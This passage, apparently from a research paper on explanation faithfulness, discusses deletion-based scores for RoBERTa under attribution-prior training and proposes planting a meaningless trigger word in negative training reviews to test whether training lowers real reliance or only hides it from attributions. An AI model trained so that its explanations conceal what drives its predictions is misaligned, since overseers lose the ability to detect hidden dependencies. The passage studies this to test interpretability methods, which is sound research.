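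Deletion scores are more informative here because they can detect the trick in the example. The rise in comprehensiveness with CAP is therefore some evidence that RoBERTa came to depend more on its top-ranked words, though the usual doubts about masked text apply. REGEX's scores are a less independent test because its training included masked copies.

A cleaner test would use a word already known to influence the classifier. An experimenter could add a meaningless word to most of the negative training reviews, then confirm that the classifier relies on it by inserting and removing it in test reviews. Training with an attribution prior that gives the word no credit should then reduce both its attribution and its effect on predictions. If only the attribution fell, the classifier would still be relying on the word, but the explanation would no longer show it.
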